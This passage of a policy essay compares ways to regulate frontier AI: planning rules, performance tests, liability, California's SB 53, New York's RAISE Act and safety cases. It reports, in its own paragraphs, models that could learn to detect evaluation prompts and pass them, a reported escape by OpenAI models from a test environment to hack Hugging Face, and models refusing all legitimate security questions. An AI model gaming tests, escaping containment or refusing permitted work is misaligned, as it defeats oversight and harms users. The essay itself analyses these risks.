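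Food safety offers some support too, since Coglianese and Crum cite a 2017 study that linked a federal planning rule for juice producers to a decline in foodborne illness. But Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, call the gains from flexible rules in general "marginal and at times only potential". Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded from four studies that management-based strategies can help but are unlikely to be significant or reliable enough to become the "mainstay" of environmental protection. Coglianese and Crum say plans also need continual updates to keep risk management from decaying. Their case for using this approach on AI rests more on the difficulty of writing anything better than on a strong record elsewhere.

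Some of the unreliability comes from differences among managers. Coglianese and Nash describe research by Robert Kagan and colleagues on pulp and paper mills in four countries, which found managers ranging from "true believers", who sought improvements beyond what the law required, to "laggards", who resisted even basic legal duties. A planning rule may add little at the first kind of mill and produce only paperwork at the second. Society can accept that if the goal is lower average pollution, but it is more serious if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

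Researchers will also find it much harder to tell whether such rules work for AI. Americans suffered an estimated 76 million foodborne illnesses a year around the time US regulators were adopting HACCP, so even a modest improvement could show up in the statistics. If a planning rule halved the cyber model's annual chance of a billion-dollar attack from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000, the chance of ten years without such an attack would rise only from 99.50 to 99.75 percent. A regulator who saw no attack in those ten years would therefore learn almost nothing about whether the rule had worked.

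Pipeline and offshore regulators have had to judge for years whether companies' safety programs are more than paperwork. According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), the US pipeline regulator began requiring operators to write their own risk-management programs nearly 20 years before the study. Its inspectors, who were used to checklists, now had to judge whether a program was adequate. The agency had trouble hiring people who could do this, partly because private firms paid more. Operators also developed expertise in risk analysis more slowly than the agency had expected. Concerned about some operators' safety performance, the agency started adding more specific instructions. Many small gas utilities wanted such instructions because they had few engineers to write plans.

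Inspecting facilities against a checklist takes far less time than auditing an operator's management systems. The US offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities, and they carried out over 20,000 inspections a year, or around 160 per inspector, a pace that is possible with a checklist. Canada's energy regulator reported that a single management-system audit could take its existing staff nearly a year. Britain and Norway employed relatively large expert staffs for fewer than 500 offshore facilities.

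There are so few frontier developers that a government could apply British-style scrutiny to them if it could hire the people. But a year-long audit would be too slow, because the developer might replace the model before the auditors had finished examining it. The auditors would need to work inside the company continuously or confine each audit to a few questions.

### Passing the test without being safe

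A substantive rule can fail even when everyone agrees on its numerical limit. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits a car's emissions of nitrogen oxides and checks them in a laboratory test. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the test and fully turned on the emissions controls only during it. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving.

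The software could do this because the test was predictable. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's finding that the software's inputs, which included barometric pressure, "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The deception came to light after a nonprofit group commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels under real driving conditions. Their puzzling results on the road and in the laboratory prompted further questions, and in September 2015, after nearly seven years of evasion, the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law.

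The EPA had seen something similar in the 1990s. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* explains that the test for heavy truck engines averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but after some time on the road, their computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to make the engines more responsive, which increased pollution. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, report that these trucks emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. They conclude that a performance rule's effectiveness depends on the quality of its test, and that regulators have to keep looking for evasion.

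A developer that knew the test requests could meet a maximum rate of harmful answers in the same way, by training its model to refuse those requests and little else. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize the test, but a model may learn to do so during training without anyone intending it. Regulators could keep the test requests secret and change them often. They could also sample how the model behaves with real customers, much as the West Virginia researchers tested the cars on the road.

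Firms can also meet a standard honestly and still defeat its purpose. The Academies give the example of child-resistant packaging, which can keep out children but also be very hard for adults to open. The developer of the cyber model could meet almost any limit on harmful answers by making the model refuse every question about software flaws. The hospital's security team would then lose the tool it needs to repair its systems. A rule on harmful answers would need a second measure, such as the share of legitimate requests that the model refuses. The Academies likewise advise regulators to track figures that the rule doesn't mention.

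### Regulating the company's conduct as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should cover large AI developers as organizations rather than particular models or uses. Their illustrative threshold is annual spending of $1 billion on advanced AI research and development.

Part of their argument is about which developers a law should cover. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 around the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's computing threshold. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would have a worse flaw than one with a computing threshold, because a developer could escape it by not looking for those abilities.

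They also point out that some dangers aren't properties of any one model. A developer might guard an algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent both. A capable model with no dangerous biological knowledge could also become a threat when combined with a weaker model that has it. A limit on each model's harmful answers would not prevent the theft or sabotage, and might well miss the combination.

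Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers with banks. US law regulates banks largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug mostly stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. Under their approach, the law also wouldn't have to define when an altered model counts as a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it had found, and report major decisions in between.

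Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that US law already has ways to treat connected firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to a second objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to smaller developers the law doesn't cover. California's law takes a middle course by setting thresholds for both computing and revenue.

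Regulation that covers the whole company can be light or strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention options ranging from disclosure alone to oversight as intensive as that of nuclear power plants, but endorse none of them.

### When a procedural duty becomes substantive

The National Academies find that regulators in high-hazard industries tend to combine management duties with rules aimed at specific sources of risk. A single requirement can also fall into both categories, depending on what officials may do with the firm's answer.

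Suppose a law requires the developer of the cyber model to set a capability threshold above which it will sell only to vetted security teams. The developer chooses "can break into a well-defended network unaided", which its model cannot do. If officials may check only that the company has a threshold and follows it, roughly as in California, the duty is procedural. If an agency can reject the threshold as too high and block sales until the company lowers it, the agency is deciding how much risk is acceptable. Both laws could use the same wording for the duty to set a threshold.

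Before starting work, offshore oil operators in Britain must satisfy the regulator that their safety plans rest on rigorous analysis. The regulator's experts examine the plans closely and help to strengthen them. US pipeline operators don't need prior approval. They keep their plans on file, and inspectors may review them once the safety program is running. American meat plants don't need prior approval either, but they break the law if their plan doesn't meet the government's requirements. They also break it if they ship contaminated food, even if their plan meets those requirements.

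An agency that can reject plans needs a criterion for doing so. If the law doesn't provide one, the agency will have to develop it case by case, and companies will learn the real requirement from its refusals. But writing everything down in advance may lead companies to take less responsibility for safety themselves. Britain and Norway have deliberately kept detailed instructions out of their offshore management rules because they feared operators would respond this way.

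A substantive rule that sets a result can also, in practice, prescribe a technology. When the EPA cut its nitrogen oxide limit for diesel engines by almost 90 percent in 2007, most manufacturers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else available at the time could meet the limit. By contrast, New Zealand's performance standards for buildings were so vague that officials struggled to enforce them. Lawyers distinguish precise rules from broad principles, and either can appear anywhere in the Academies' grid.

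The law must also assign the burden of proof. Any serious doubt about whether the developer's threshold is low enough would keep the cyber model off the market if the developer had the burden, but not if the agency had to show that the threshold was too high. Because estimates of that model's risk are so uncertain, the burden of proof would often decide the case.

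## How to choose who decides, and when

No matter who bears the burden of proof, someone has to decide what counts as meeting a safety requirement. A legislature can have this decided before a model is released or after it has done harm. Economists studied this choice for other risks decades before frontier AI existed.

### The cost of writing a rule

A speed limit of 70 miles per hour tells drivers what the law requires before they set out. If the law instead imposes a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a court decides exactly what that requires later, when it considers what a particular driver did. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, would call the speed limit a rule and the duty a standard. This kind of standard is unrelated to the technical standards that standards bodies publish, so "open standard" is a clearer name for it.

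Rules usually take more effort to create, because somebody has to work out in advance what the law should require. Open standards usually take more effort to use, because people have to work out what the law expects before they act, and a court or agency has to do so again afterwards.

Suppose an agency is considering a detailed rule on how to test models like the cyber model before release. The studies, trial runs and consultations would cost $30 million. Under the existing duty to have "adequate safeguards", lawyers, outside experts and officials argue over each release decision, and the rule would reduce the cost of those arguments by $0.5 million per decision. If six developers each make five release decisions a year, the rule saves $15 million a year. That means a net loss of $15 million if new models make the rule obsolete after one year, and a net gain of $15 million if it lasts three.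 The table gives the net result, in millions of dollars, for other numbers of decisions.

| Release decisions per year | Rule lasts one year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −25 | −20 | −15 |
| 30 | −15 | 0 | +15 |
| 60 | 0 | +30 | +60 |

A speed limit applies to millions of journeys a day, so almost any sensible limit is worth the effort of setting it. Frontier developers make few release decisions, so a rule for those decisions has to last longer to be worth the effort. States can share the work by copying one another, as New York and Illinois did with most of California's definition of catastrophic risk. They can also start with rules that are likely to last, such as the two-person rule for copying model weights.

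An obsolete rule can do further damage if nobody repeals it. Suppose the testing rule is useful for one year but stays in force for three. In the second and third years, developers have to run a pointless test and then work out separately whether the model is safe, which adds $0.2 million to each decision. The total loss grows from $15 million to $27 million.

Legal and drafting costs are only part of the comparison. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A rule with a net cost of $15 million on the figures above would still be worth writing if better compliance prevented more than $15 million in expected harm. At the original risk estimate for the cyber model, $500,000 a year, the rule would have to remove all the risk from thirty such models for a year to break even. If the true risk were ten times higher, it would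 have to remove only a tenth of the risk from those models.

People often complain that rules cover too much or too little. A ban on any model that can write attack code would deprive a hospital's security team of a useful tool, yet miss a model that explains an attack without writing the code. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A legislature could fix much of the problem with a more detailed rule, perhaps one that exempts sales to vetted security teams. That rule would take more work to write but would still settle the matter in advance.

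These figures are all based on the assumption that $30 million would be enough to produce the right rule. But a regulator can't learn how often criminals will try to misuse a model by drafting rules, however long it spends on them. When a regulator can't find the answer, it may be better to make the company bear the consequences of its own judgment.

### Regulation before harm or liability after it

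Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares rules imposed in advance with the threat of a lawsuit after an accident. Shavell bases the choice between them on who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

One argument for liability is that officials don't need to know the best level of care for developers to have a reason to choose it. Suppose a developer spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident causing harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was. Its own expected costs are then also *x* + *p(x)h*, as *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains, so minimizing them leads it to the same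 level of care.

At the original estimate, the $5 million identity checks from the earlier example cost twenty times the expected damage they prevent, so a developer facing strict liability would leave them out. Suppose the developer instead estimates from its private logs that the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is 1 in 50. Halving that chance with the checks would prevent $10 million of expected damage, so the developer would introduce them even if no regulator had seen the logs.

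Developers know more than officials about their own models and what safeguards cost, but not necessarily about the attackers. A government's intelligence services may have better information about criminal gangs, and an agency that receives incident reports from every developer can notice patterns that no single company would.

Liability also requires victims to trace the harm to the developer. A hospital may never learn which model helped the gang that attacked it, and if thieves are running a stolen copy, even the developer has no record of what they did with it. Courts could offset this by raising damages. If victims can establish responsibility in only one case out of five, damages under Shavell's formula would be five times the harm, or $5 billion for a billion-dollar attack. The developer may be unable to pay that much, and a company that can't pay for a disaster has too little financial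 reason to prevent it.

Small losses can go unpunished for a different reason. People rarely sue when the case would cost more than they lost. If a fraud that relies on the model takes $200 from each of 100,000 people, the total is $20 million, but no single victim has much reason to hire a lawyer.

Courts have an advantage in administrative cost. Under the negligence rule, a court examines a company's conduct only if harm occurs, whereas regulators check companies whether or not anything has gone wrong (Shavell 2012). Suppose that inspecting the developer of the cyber model costs $10 million a year and that a trial after a billion-dollar attack would cost $500 million. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 2,000 a year, the expected cost of the trial is only $250,000 a year. The inspections would also cost twenty times the expected damage, which is $500,000 a year. Even if they removed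 all the risk, they would be worth paying for only if the chance of an attack were above 1 in 100 a year or the possible harm were much larger than $1 billion.

Each case that does reach the courts is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. He therefore considers insurance the better way to compensate people and justifies liability mainly by the accidents it prevents.

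The developer's knowledge of its own system and the low expected cost of trials are reasons to rely on liability for the cyber model, while the size of the possible damages and the difficulty of tracing an attack are reasons to regulate it. Shavell finds that the activities governments already regulate heavily, especially those with significant hazards to health or the environment, ought to face direct constraints. Frontier AI could cause harm on a similar scale, but regulators have less experience with it.

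Legislatures can also combine regulation and liability. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. In that model, neither is always better, and using both is generally an improvement. An agency could require certain protections against theft of model weights, since thieves are hard to trace and the protections suit every developer. It could let the company decide how strong to make its request filter, since the company has the logs, and courts could award damages if the filter proves too weak.

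Most accident law uses negligence, under which a company that took enough care pays nothing for the harm that still occurs. Such a company has no financial reason to release fewer models. If ten models each carry $500,000 a year in expected damage despite careful safeguards, other people bear that $5 million. Shavell extends the point to any conduct that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. A court could decide fairly easily that a developer should have checked identities, but it would be much harder to decide that the developer should never have trained the model. To influence whether developers train a model, a legislature would have to regulate that decision in advance or make them pay for harm regardless of how careful they were.

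### How specific to be, and who supplies the detail

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to frontier AI. They place legal requirements on a scale from principles, which companies interpret for themselves (such as a duty to make systems "safe and secure"), to rules that require or forbid specific conduct. They judge each requirement separately, because a law might sensibly be vague about testing but exact about reporting.

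The first question is how specific a requirement should be at most. A specific rule makes sense where people understand the risk well, know what conduct would reduce it and place a high value on legal certainty. If a company's interests differ greatly from the public's, the law should either prescribe what the company must do or provide for close supervision of how it interprets a broad principle.

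They then consider whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should write the detailed requirements. They favor a body that has the necessary expertise and information, can update the requirements often enough and shares the public's aims. A regulator that delegates the work should be able to supervise the result. Legislatures usually take the longest to revise a requirement, but standards bodies can also be slow when many parties have to agree. A regulator might hesitate to hand important details to an industry-dominated body, especially if the regulator couldn't take the task back.

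The answers to these questions support a broad principle for testing the cyber model. Finding out everything a model can do takes suitable tools, carefully written instructions and sometimes extra training. The techniques that work vary between models, and the developer's staff know them best. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise against prescribing detailed testing methods for now, even in voluntary standards. But a regulator can already write specific rules for reporting, because officials know fairly well what kinds of information they need, and companies may want to withhold it to protect their trade secrets.

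They advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and independent outsiders closely supervise how developers follow them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. The law would probably acquire more rules as good practices emerged. Under this supervision, a developer might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. Some regulators might also work permanently in the developers' offices.

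Schuett and colleagues recommend broad principles only in combination with supervision. California's law has the flexibility of broad principles without most of the supervision, since it doesn't penalize a weak framework. The European Union comes closer to the proposal because its AI Office can demand corrective steps. Anyone who defends California's approach by arguing that the science is too young for detailed rules still needs another answer to the problem of supervision.

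### The nuclear comparison

US nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from rules toward principles. Regulators first imposed specific requirements on power plants to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptable. Those requirements didn't prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979, and people also considered them too burdensome. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began moving toward a more principle-based approach in the 1990s.

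Schuett and colleagues note that early nuclear regulators had more relevant expertise than the companies they regulated, because the US military had developed the technology first. That made it reasonable for them to begin with detailed rules. AI regulators, by contrast, started with less expertise than the developers, which is a reason to let the companies propose safeguards and have officials examine them.

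The nuclear case is also a warning against adopting comprehensive AI rules now, since a serious accident happened even though expert regulators had written detailed requirements. It is weaker evidence for principles, because one accident under the old rules doesn't show that a broader duty would have prevented it.

Other industries had similar trouble. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how energy, petrochemical and transport companies traditionally demonstrated safety by following product design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that this didn't encourage companies to assess their systems comprehensively. Safety cases emerged as an alternative in which the developer chooses the methods, but reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer gives them convincing arguments that it is safe.

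### Which assumptions still hold in late 2026

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions and accept that relying more on rules might be better if any of them proved wrong. They wrote in 2024, before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws and before the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied.

They assumed that the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, and the case for that assumption is now stronger. OpenAI's models have gained abilities that nobody predicted, and their pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026. A detailed capability test written today could therefore soon be out of date.

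Testing is still too immature for rules, but it is less clear that other safety practices are. Every scheme that CSIS compared now includes safety frameworks and risk assessments, and the EU Code already recommends a minimum testing period. Legislatures could specify some of these practices in more detail without waiting for a full science of AI safety. Schuett and colleagues allowed for such exceptions.

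Developers are probably still best placed to invent new safeguards, as the proposal also assumes, because they have unrestricted access to their own models and more money than other research institutions. If outside researchers gained similar access, this reason for leaving the methods to developers would weaken.

OpenAI's account of how its September pause hurt it against competitors supports the assumption that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. But Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether conflicting incentives are a reason to prefer principles or rules. A company under commercial pressure could exploit a loophole in a rule or choose a convenient interpretation of a principle.

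They also expected frontier developers to cope with legal uncertainty, because there were only a handful of them, each worth billions of dollars. This reasoning fits California's heavier duties, which apply only to companies with large revenues, but it may not fit every company covered by the EU's lower computing threshold. Uncertainty can also reduce safety even when developers have plenty of money, because a developer that can't tell whether its rivals are being as careful has less reason to hold back. If a clear rule applied to all of them, a developer would lose less ground to its rivals by being careful.

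Another assumption was that regulators lack information, which has become less true. The AI Office can now require companies to answer its questions, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Expertise is harder to acquire than information, as the US pipeline regulator found, and AI developers offer much higher salaries than other research institutions.

The proposal depends most on the remaining assumption, that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since a reviewer can find a gap in an argument without being able to design the missing safeguard. But Buhl and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the earlier proposal, report criticism that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. They found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although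 most practitioners consider them effective.

Their own illustration of a safety case shows some of the difficulty. It defines unacceptable risk as at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. No test could directly measure a probability that small, so the developer argues that the model lacks the abilities needed for such an event, and supports this with test results, reports from outside testers and forecasts of how much users could improve the model after release. A reviewer would have to decide whether the list of dangerous abilities was complete and whether the tests had found everything the model could do. That requires much of the same knowledge as writing a detailed testing rule.

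Regulators have hardly begun to test the assumption on frontier AI. The AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months by December 2026, and the auditors in Illinois won't have to judge whether developers' frameworks are good enough. If officials can't make that judgment, a law built on broad principles will leave developers to decide what is adequate. A few specific rules might then protect the public better, even if some soon became outdated, because an inspector could at least check whether a company had obeyed them.

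## Requirements written by developers

Frontier developers wrote most of the specific promises that American officials can enforce against them. Companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. California then made the frameworks compulsory for large developers through SB 53, whose opening findings describe them as an established "industry best practice". New York will do the same in January 2027. Both states left most of the content to the companies.

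### How a promise becomes binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, Public.Law). The words "comply with" make the plans a company describes there legally binding. The penalty clause covers any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" (SB 53, AGORA copy).

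Suppose the developer of the cyber model promises in its framework to test its request filter every week and to suspend public access whenever the filter blocks fewer than 99 percent of malicious requests. One week the filter blocks 97 percent, and the company leaves the model online. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million without proving that anyone suffered harm or that 99 percent was a sensible figure. If the company had promised only to "monitor the filter's performance", leaving the model online would not have broken that promise, and the Attorney General could not sue on that ground.

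The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that measured 97 percent and published 99 percent would break this rule, but one that measured 99 percent on a poor set of test requests it had reason to trust probably wouldn't.

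The penalty may be too small to change a company's decision. If the framework promises the identity checks that cost $5 million a year and the developer quietly drops them, a single penalty would be at most a fifth of what it saves in a year. The Attorney General might count each month or each unchecked customer as a separate violation, but the act doesn't define a violation. The developer could also avoid the breach by taking the promise out of its framework. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it wouldn't need any official to accept the justification.

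California's legislature considered stricter requirements. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", and one version would have required outside audits from 2030. The final act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten listed subjects and doesn't require audits.

### The ban that New York removed

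New York's original law went further than either version of California's bill. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text that Hochul signed in December 2025, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined "deploy" to include internal use other than training and evaluation, so the ban would have covered a model that only employees could use.

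The amendment did remove this ban. The bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) repeals the whole article and replaces it with one that takes much of its wording from California and has no equivalent prohibition. Cooley reads the change the same way. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original also let the Attorney General ask a court for an order against the company, whereas the new section on violations mentions only monetary penalties. Cooley also says the amendment deleted an annual audit requirement, but the text Hochul signed in December doesn't contain one.

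The table uses the five parts of a safety requirement to show how much each law leaves to the developer.

| Part | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | The original RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Set by statute: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Set by statute: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Measure | Developer chooses | Developer chooses, but safeguards must be "appropriate" |
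| Threshold | Developer chooses | Statute forbids "unreasonable risk", which a court would interpret |
| Evidence | Developer chooses the tests and publishes summaries | Developer chooses the tests and keeps records that would let outsiders repeat them |
| Action | Developer describes how it reviews its safeguards before release | No deployment if the risk is unreasonable |

New York's wording remains slightly stricter than California's. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, so a sentence such as "we use appropriate tests" might meet California's requirement but not New York's.

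The deleted ban was vague. A court would have had to decide whether a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack was unreasonable, and the developer could only have guessed the answer before release. But it would have allowed someone outside the company to find the safeguards inadequate even if the developer had followed its own plan. Under the new text, an Attorney General who thinks a framework is too weak has to find a broken promise, a missing document or report, or a misleading statement.

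### The case for developer authorship

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, partly because the law lets developers choose how to implement their safety measures. A developer's engineers know which safeguards failed in last week's tests and what it would cost to repair them. A legislature would have to get that information from the company, and it might be out of date by the time of the vote.

Developers can also change their rules faster. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Four months later, by 18 November, OpenAI had cut frontier training off from the live internet and was using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). New York's legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect 22 months later, after a rewrite. OpenAI's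 speed is somewhat less reassuring because the rules it had written before July didn't prevent the attack.

Companies that write their own requirements can try different methods at the same time. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, while OpenAI has begun to prepare safety cases. Legislators can later require the methods that work, as they did with safety frameworks. A 2023 statute prescribing a single format might have prevented some of these experiments.

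Publication also gives outsiders something to criticize. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights the disclosure, in Anthropic's second risk report, of an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) relevant to chemical and biological risks. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Mowshowitz, who was at first skeptical of such reports, credits the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) with revealing alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. But the gap lasted almost a year, which is a reason not to rely on a company's own checks.

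### The case against it

At OpenAI, the people who decide on safeguards also run the business. Under the company's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Suppose delaying the cyber model by a month would cost $40 million in sales. Even if the managers think the true risk is ten times the original estimate, the expected damage is only $5 million a year, and most of it would fall on other people. With those incentives, even honest managers could find the evidence for release persuasive.

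Frameworks are also hard to compare. OpenAI's labels, "High" and "Critical", describe what a model can do. Anthropic's risk reports use labels such as "very low" and "low" for the danger that remains. The same model could therefore be "High" on OpenAI's scale and "low" on Anthropic's without the companies disagreeing about the facts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by having outside reviewers grade the companies. Anthropic received the best overall grade, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades show how the companies compare, but even the best company's safeguards could be inadequate.

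Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 sets no minimum for a framework. In its view, a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. That example may go too far, because the act defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and an Attorney General could argue that such a statement isn't a framework. A few pages of weak protocols would be much harder to challenge.

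The group also argues that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The text supports this reading. A developer must describe how it approaches "applying mitigations" and then do what it has described, so any duty to act comes from its own promise. A developer that promised in its framework for the cyber model to suspend access when testers find a way around the filter must do so, but one that promised only that senior managers would "consider appropriate steps" can leave the model online once they have considered them. But SB 53 doesn't displace duties under other laws, so a company that ignored a known danger could still face a lawsuit.

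A penalty for breaking promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. If only the newer document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could probably abandon one of those extra practices without breaching it. OpenAI also expects to revise the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its processes and legal requirements change.

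Promises outside the official framework can still have legal consequences. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company's safety promises were deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition.

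### How companies have weakened their commitments

OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced firm commitments with looser ones. The examples in the table come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a public pledge by Sam Altman.

| Commitment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI may release a model | December 2023: "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | April 2025: no release of a model at the High threshold until its risks "are sufficiently minimized" |
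| When Anthropic will stop training | 2023: a pause whenever its safety measures fall behind its models' abilities | February 2026: no general promise to pause regardless of what competitors do |
| What outside evaluators may see at OpenAI | September 2026: "employee-level access" | November 2026: "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" |

The first change is partly one of wording, because OpenAI also assigned the "medium" score itself. But readers could check a release more easily against a published score than against the word "sufficiently". The April 2025 revision also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

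Anthropic gave up its promise on the grounds that a pause by one company would achieve little if its competitors carried on. Its newer policy distinguishes the measures it will take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. The argument is reasonable, but competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and people who had relied on the promise had no say in its removal.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators but concludes they fall short of Altman's pledge two months earlier. He hopes the pilot will lead to the fuller access Altman promised.

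SB 53 would not have prevented any of these changes. It lets a company amend its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification. A chief executive's pledge may never have been in the framework. A sincere promise also doesn't become a false statement just because the company later abandons it.

Companies sometimes tighten their rules too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, tightening access across its research systems and pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run. A law that forbade companies to relax any commitment would still allow such improvements, but it would discourage companies from making strict promises they might later regret. A legislature could instead let companies tighten safeguards freely but require an official's approval before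 they relax one. The official would then need a way to tell which changes make the public less safe.

### Safety cases

A framework covers a company's models in general, whereas a safety case covers one system and starts with a claim specific enough to be proved false. For the cyber model, the claim might be that releasing it publicly creates less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a billion-dollar attack.

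The developer then argues for this claim by dividing it into smaller ones. If it can cut each criminal group's chance of getting useful help from 5 percent to 1 percent, the original estimate becomes 20 × 0.01 × 1/2,000, or exactly 1 in 10,000 a year. The argument therefore works if there are no more than twenty groups, each has less than a 1 percent chance of getting useful help, and such help leads to a billion-dollar attack no more than one time in 2,000.

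Each of these smaller claims needs evidence. To test the second, the developer could hire security experts to act like criminal groups, rewording and retrying their requests for weeks. By the statistical rule used earlier for the filter, about 300 of these campaigns would all have to fail to give 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below 1 percent. The developer would probably have to support the other two claims with intelligence about criminal groups and expert judgment, which are weaker evidence.

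A reviewer then challenges the case, and might point out that thieves could run a stolen copy without the filter. Suppose the weights have a 1 percent chance of being stolen each year, and the thieves then have a 1 in 50 chance of carrying out a billion-dollar attack. Theft alone adds a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit. The developer must improve its security or withdraw the claim, even if all 300 campaigns failed.

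A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If the developer can't answer the reviewer's objection, the model stays off the market, even if the reviewer can't prove that a theft will happen. Under New York's deleted ban, the Attorney General would normally have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. With a safety case, someone still has to decide whether the hired experts realistically represented attackers and whether 1 in 10,000 was the right limit.

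In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyze rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behavior. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. A model now needs to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before its release to customers.

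During training, when OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, OpenAI depends more on the model's own alignment and on system-level controls. The company says that its requirements slow releases and that it holds back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its standards.

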